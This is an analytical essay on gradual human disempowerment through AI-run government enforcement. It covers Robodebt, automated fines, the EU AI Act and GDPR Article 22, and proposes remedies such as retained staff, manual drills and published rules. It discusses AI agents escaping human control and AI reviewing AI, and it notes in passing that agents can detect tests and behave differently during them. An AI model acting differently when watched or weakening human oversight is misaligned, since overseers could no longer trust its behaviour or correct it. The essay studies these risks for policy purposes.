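Robodebt ended because journalists, tribunal members and lawyers outside the department could still recognise an unlawful debt. If AI had been doing most of their work too, fewer people would have been able to judge the scheme. Gradual disempowerment is the loss of this kind of ability across a whole society.

### Why governments have needed people

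*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people keep governments on their side deliberately, by voting and protesting, and also just by being necessary, because a government needs people to staff its offices, pay its taxes and fight its wars. The sociologist Charles Tilly, whom the paper cites, thought this dependence had made states more responsive. A country that needed skilled workers and willing soldiers had a reason to build schools and extend political rights.

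Governments depend on people most directly for enforcement. Even a dictator needs police officers and soldiers, who come from the population and can refuse an order. Officials in a democracy can also soften a law they find too harsh, as a New York district attorney described by Lipsky did for addicts who faced life sentences.

AI could weaken the checks on government power. If AI systems did most of the work in the economy, a government could fund itself by taxing their profits and would have less reason to keep its citizens educated and productive. Automated police and weapons might never refuse an order, and better surveillance could let a government stop protests before they grew. If AI drafted, interpreted and applied the law, officials would have less discretion, and citizens might no longer understand the rules.

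Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to hand enforcement to AI for ordinary reasons, such as cutting costs and keeping up with rival states. The early results might even be popular, with less crime, less petty corruption and better public services. Elections would continue, but politicians would increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what existing laws meant. A government would also risk less by ignoring its citizens once it no longer needed them.

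Their main historical evidence is the rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing its people, and tends to be less answerable to them. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that established institutions can survive a windfall. Norway is only a partial test, because it still taxes its citizens and needs them to work.

Pensioners are a harder case for the theory. Most no longer work and none will fight, yet governments in rich democracies court them because they vote. Votes therefore seem to protect people whose labour the state does not need. A defender of the theory could reply that votes count only if officials hand over power and soldiers refuse to keep a defeated government in office. If machines did those jobs, the protection would depend on who controlled the machines. On this view, automating the police is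 a much bigger step than automating office work.

### AI agents as enforcers

In *Superintelligence and Law*, the legal scholar Kolt (2026) considers what would happen if AI agents (programs that pursue complex goals with little supervision) came to outperform people at most tasks. These agents might look for tax evasion and benefit fraud, or watch street cameras for traffic violations and issue citations. Kolt suggests they could eventually decide which laws to enforce, how, and against whom.

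This would move discretion further than the cases so far. With Dutch speeding fines, a court or a journalist could in principle find the line of code that contained a programmer's choice. An agent with a general instruction to reduce fraud would make choices that nobody had written down. Citizens could still examine its record, but there might be no rule to dispute.

Kolt warns that such agents could make civil disobedience impossible, for example by policing online conversation so thoroughly that nobody could use it to organise. They could also obstruct reform, as Mulligan and Günther feared. Kolt adds that people who want to challenge a law might face a penalty before they can get to court.

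However, a penalty is often what allows a person to go to court. Masterton and Amato could sue the Australian government because it had already claimed money from them. An early penalty blocks a challenge mainly when it takes away the means to bring one, for instance by freezing the bank account that would have paid the lawyer. An automated system that can do this within seconds is therefore more dangerous than one that sends a bill.

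Whoever controls the agents would also gain power. The companies that build the agents could have them overlook certain laws, or enforce them more strictly, to suit their business. An authoritarian government could use the agents against dissidents. In both cases some people are still in charge, so voters or courts could restore the balance of power by replacing or restraining them. Kulveit and colleagues worry about a later stage, when even those at the top mostly approve what their systems recommend. Kolt also considers the possibility that people lose control of the agents altogether.

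AI may also change the rules. According to Kolt, a Brazilian city used AI to draft legislation in 2023, and the United Arab Emirates has said it plans to do so nationally. Legal philosophers such as Lon Fuller hold that rules count as law only if they are public, general, understandable, reasonably stable and possible to obey. Rules that AI rewrote faster than anyone could read them would fail several of these tests. Kolt acknowledges that AI might also make laws more consistent, which would strengthen the rule of law.

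Only a few companies make the leading models, so the agent that drafts a statute and the agent that judges cases under it could run on the same model. A court would then be less likely to notice a mistake in the statute, because its agent might reason the same way as the drafting agent.

Kolt says nobody can predict precisely how or when any of this will happen, and much of the argument depends on agents more capable than today's. But power can be concentrated without such agents. Robodebt used simple arithmetic, and a few senior officials kept it going for years.

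### How a handover could become permanent

People can hand over a task without losing control of it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that people may keep the right to decide, a replacement for the AI, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Disempowerment becomes permanent only if all realistic ways back disappear. They also insist that each step towards permanent disempowerment needs its own evidence, since blocking one essential step can prevent it.

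For enforcement, the path might have five steps:

1. The staff who did the work leave.
2. The skills fade, or new people never learn them.
3. Rules become too numerous or change too fast for people to apply.
4. AI reviews the decisions of AI.
5. Switching the system off costs more than anyone will pay.

Staff leave because agencies usually automate partly to save on wages. Suppose an agency has 1,000 caseworkers when it automates, a tenth of those remaining leave each year, and it replaces none of them. After ten years it has 349 people who have done the job, and after twenty it has 122. Nobody decides at any point to abolish the agency's enforcement capacity. An agency can stop this loss by continuing to recruit, but it has to justify the expense every year while the software appears to be working.

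Skills may not fade when people stop using them. The Norwegian colonoscopy study found no clear loss among experienced doctors after they stopped using AI, and federal judges used their discretion as soon as they got it back. The greater danger is that nobody learns the work. Kulveit and colleagues describe "anticipatory disinvestment," in which people and firms stop building skills that they expect AI to replace, even before it can do so. Law students might avoid welfare law because they expect software to take over the field, and the resulting shortage of welfare lawyers would then become a reason to buy the software. Agencies can interrupt this by having recruits decide real cases before they see the AI's answer.

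The third step would be harder to reverse. People can enforce only as many rules as they can learn, which roughly limits how complicated an enforceable law can be. Software removes that limit. No patrol officer could enforce Casey and Niblett's microdirectives, which include personal speed limits. A government that wanted officers to take over again would first have to write a simpler law. It could avoid this by adopting only rules that a trained person could apply by hand. Kulveit and colleagues similarly propose requiring that AI systems or their outputs stay highly understandable to people. But the law would lose some of the precision that made microdirectives attractive.

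AI will probably review AI decisions because there will be too many for people to read. Kolt discusses this as a way to supervise agents more capable than their human overseers, but calls it neither trivial nor risk-free. AI agents can often detect tests and behave differently during them, so good test results may be a poor guide to how they do ordinary work. To check the AI reviewers, people could decide a random sample of cases themselves, without seeing any AI's assessment, and compare their decisions with the AI's.

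*The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) describes how a person can lose control at this stage while still signing every decision. Its model is imperial China, where Tang emperors used palace eunuchs as messengers because the regular bureaucracy was slow. The messengers gradually gained the power to put some reports ahead of others, and so to decide what the emperor treated as urgent. He still had the final word, but on matters others had selected. Software that searches the files, summarises the evidence and drafts the decision can similarly shape what an official sees. An official who would need a day to check the file but only a minute to approve the draft will usually approve it.

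Niu also compared countries from 2016 to 2024 and found that those with more capable and digitalised governments had fewer publicly recorded AI failures, after adjusting for the growth of their AI sectors. This could equally be because efficient agencies fix mistakes before they become public or because they make fewer mistakes. Agencies do sometimes fix mistakes quietly, as Human Services did when it recalculated Masterton's debt, but one case cannot explain a pattern across countries. As a remedy, Niu proposes "auditable friction," which includes recording what evidence the software showed the official and what it left out.

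By the fifth step, an agency that switches off its software has to pay for staff, training and a backlog all at once. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) argues that sensible institutions will not make this investment, because it would compete for funding with a system that already works. In Sahoo's simulation, human capacity falls past the point of recovery in 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 if people have formal ways to contest decisions. These figures come from the model's assumptions rather than from any real agency, so they are not a forecast. But the basic problem also arose in Toronto, where switching off the cameras cut off the money that paid for traffic police.

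A country can hand over most of the enforcement of one rule to automated systems without much harm. The Netherlands has had automated speeding fines for decades, yet police can still stop drivers, and the head of the fines agency could criticise the penalties in public. The danger comes when courts, newspapers, regulators and police all hand over their work, so that none can correct the others.

Kulveit and colleagues expect this to happen because the same incentives apply everywhere and a remedy in one place can create a weakness in another. For example, if the state supported everyone who lost their job to AI, those people would be safe from poverty but would depend on the government they were supposed to hold to account.

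### Why the handover might be reversible

An agency can change a central system quickly because a correction to one program reaches every case on the same day. When it gives a new instruction to 10,000 officers, their habits and opinions can slow the change. Australia stopped issuing debts based on averaging alone by announcing the change, and Ontario's cameras were off two weeks after the legislature voted. Voters in Arlington and Cleveland also got rid of cameras.

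These examples show that democracies can use their authority, but all of them except Robodebt concern traffic cameras, which are unpopular, easy to see and not essential to anything else. Nobody has organised a referendum on the software that banks use to monitor payments. A government that controls a central system can also make enforcement harsher overnight as easily as it can end it.

Officials who can refuse an order sometimes use that power to undermine democracy. Boston housing officials got around a rule meant to integrate public housing by using the kind of discretion that Kulveit and colleagues value as a check on the state. Software would have applied the rule, so whether automation weakens self-government depends partly on whether the greater threat is a government that abuses its power or officials who defy a legitimate one. Automated enforcement is less dangerous in a country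 with fair elections and honest courts than in one that is losing them, but it remains in place if those institutions weaken.

AI could also help citizens understand and contest rules. A Robodebt recipient could have used a language model to learn that her letter relied on average income, list the payslips she needed and draft her appeal. Kulveit and colleagues themselves suggest AI delegates that would represent people's interests faithfully and keep pace with automated institutions. They also fear a legal system that citizens could not deal with at all without AI.

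People already rely on accountants and lawyers without losing the ability to govern themselves, but there are many lawyers, and they disagree with one another. If the citizen's assistant ran on the same model as the agency's enforcer, it might miss the mistakes she needed it to find. Easier appeals could also push agencies towards the fourth step, because an office that received ten times as many appeals would be tempted to have AI answer them.

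The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that events will move so fast. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI to spread slowly, much as electricity did, because organisations need decades to rearrange their work around a new technology. They also expect people to stay in control and more jobs to consist of supervising AI.

Parts of the public sector fit this description well. Michigan was still planning to replace its unemployment software ten years after the false fraud findings began. Companies can move much faster. Meta needed no new law or public budget to hand about half of its human review to language models. Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast is therefore more plausible for courts than for platforms.

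Slow adoption would give people more time to notice a problem, but experienced staff would still retire in the meantime. A future in which most people supervise AI also depends on their being able to do it, which Green's critique of human oversight calls into question.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act is the most detailed legal attempt to keep people in charge. Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The requirement for authority is sensible, since Robodebt's compliance officers lacked it.

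None of this applies yet. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in law enforcement, were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed them to 2 December 2027, National Law Review reports. For AI built into regulated products, European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) gives a date of 2 August 2028. The rules were delayed partly because the European standards bodies had missed two deadlines for the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance. By October 2026 they had published only one of the standards.

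The AI Act's definition of AI probably excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so Article 14 might not apply to a European version of Robodebt. The article also provides for someone to stop a system but does not require that anyone be able to do the system's work afterwards, which is also necessary for taking enforcement back.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, also covers simple software. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, describes this as a general ban with listed exceptions, such as when the person explicitly consents or a contract requires the decision. Governments mostly rely on another exception, which allows such decisions when a law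 authorises them and provides suitable safeguards. A separate EU directive sets a similar rule for criminal enforcement.

The exception for authorised decisions has some value because a government that wants to automate a decision completely needs a legal basis, which gives parliament an occasion to debate the change. Bovens and Zouridis found that no such debate ever took place about the Dutch transformation as a whole. The word "alone" is a greater weakness than the exception, because an agency can avoid the ban by having a person approve each result. If she approves everything, the agency pays her salary but her review adds very little judgment.

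The European Commission has proposed to loosen Article 22. AK Europa says the change would abandon the general ban and make automated decisions easier. In March, *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, reported that an early compromise text among the member states appeared to have dropped this part of the proposal. The member states agreed their common position on the wider package on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that the European Parliament is expected to settle its position in February, after which the two sides will negotiate. Until they finish, the current Article 22 remains in force.

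Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI, including compulsory human oversight, to serve "mostly as stopgaps." The more money or speed a limit sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get round it, and a country that accepts the loss may fall behind one that does not. The postponed start of the high-risk rules gives this prediction some support, although the delay is probably due in large part to missing standards rather than competition. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about incentives, safeguards that sacrifice little money or speed should last longest.

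### Expiry dates, staff, drills and published rules

An expiry date ends the legal authority for a system unless the legislature renews it. Without one, a system usually continues until somebody musters the votes to stop it. Such clauses have a mixed record in other areas. The US Congress put expiry dates on several surveillance powers in the 2001 Patriot Act, then renewed them repeatedly before letting three lapse in 2020. Expiry dates therefore seem better at prompting debate than at changing policy. Ministers would probably have tried to renew Robodebt in 2017, when they were still defending it, but a renewal bill might have brought out the legal advice that officials had kept from the Ombudsman.

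An expiry date also gives legislators little real choice if nobody can do the work once the system stops, because they will nearly always renew the system rather than go without enforcement. The clause would work better if it required the agency to show, before each vote, how it would enforce the law without the software.

Retaining some experienced staff addresses this directly, and even a small number could make a large difference. Suppose an agency needs 1,000 caseworkers, each experienced person can train two recruits a year, and the recruits can train others the year after. The workforce then triples every year:

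| Experienced staff retained | Years until the agency has 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 300 | 2 |
| 100 | 3 |
| 30 | 4 |
| 10 | 5 |
| None | No one to train the recruits |

In this invented example, cutting the retained staff from 300 to 30 adds only two years to the rebuilding, but cutting it from ten to none means the agency has to reinvent the work. Real rebuilding would be slower, because some recruits would leave and the trainers would also have cases to decide. Nobody seems to have tested how few people are enough to preserve such a skill.

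The evidence for retaining staff comes mainly from places that still had people to do the work, such as Cleveland after its camera ban and Wikipedia during ClueBot NG's outages. Sahoo proposes requiring a supermajority to cut the budgets for such staff, which would help protect them from yearly savings drives. It would also protect staff who could no longer do the work, so the agency would need some way to check that they still could.

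Manual drills could provide that check. Each year, an agency could have people decide 400 randomly chosen cases without seeing the software's answers, then compare the two sets of decisions. That is enough cases to estimate how often people and the software disagree to within about five percentage points. At two hours a case, the drill would take 800 hours, or roughly half of one person's working year. Where the answers differed, another person could work out which answer was correct. This would reveal errors by both the software and the staff.

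A drill of this size measures skill with little work but does little to maintain it. If 20 caseworkers share 400 cases, each handles only 20 a year. The Polish colonoscopy study suggests that more practice may not solve the problem either. People who know they are in a drill may also try harder than they would in an ordinary week. Wikipedia's outages were a better test in this respect because nobody had planned them.

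Publishing the rules, thresholds and error rates costs little and has the clearest support from the cases. Wikipedia's editors could argue about ClueBot NG's error limit because it was public, whereas most people with a Robodebt bill had no way of knowing that others had the same objection. Publication could also reveal the third step on the path early, because anyone could see whether the rules were getting longer or changing more often. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the complexity of legislation for this reason.

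Some secrecy is legitimate. A bank that published the exact pattern of deposits that triggers an alert would show money launderers how to avoid one. In such cases, an outside auditor could see the rules instead, if its staff understood them and did not rely on the bank's own model to explain them.
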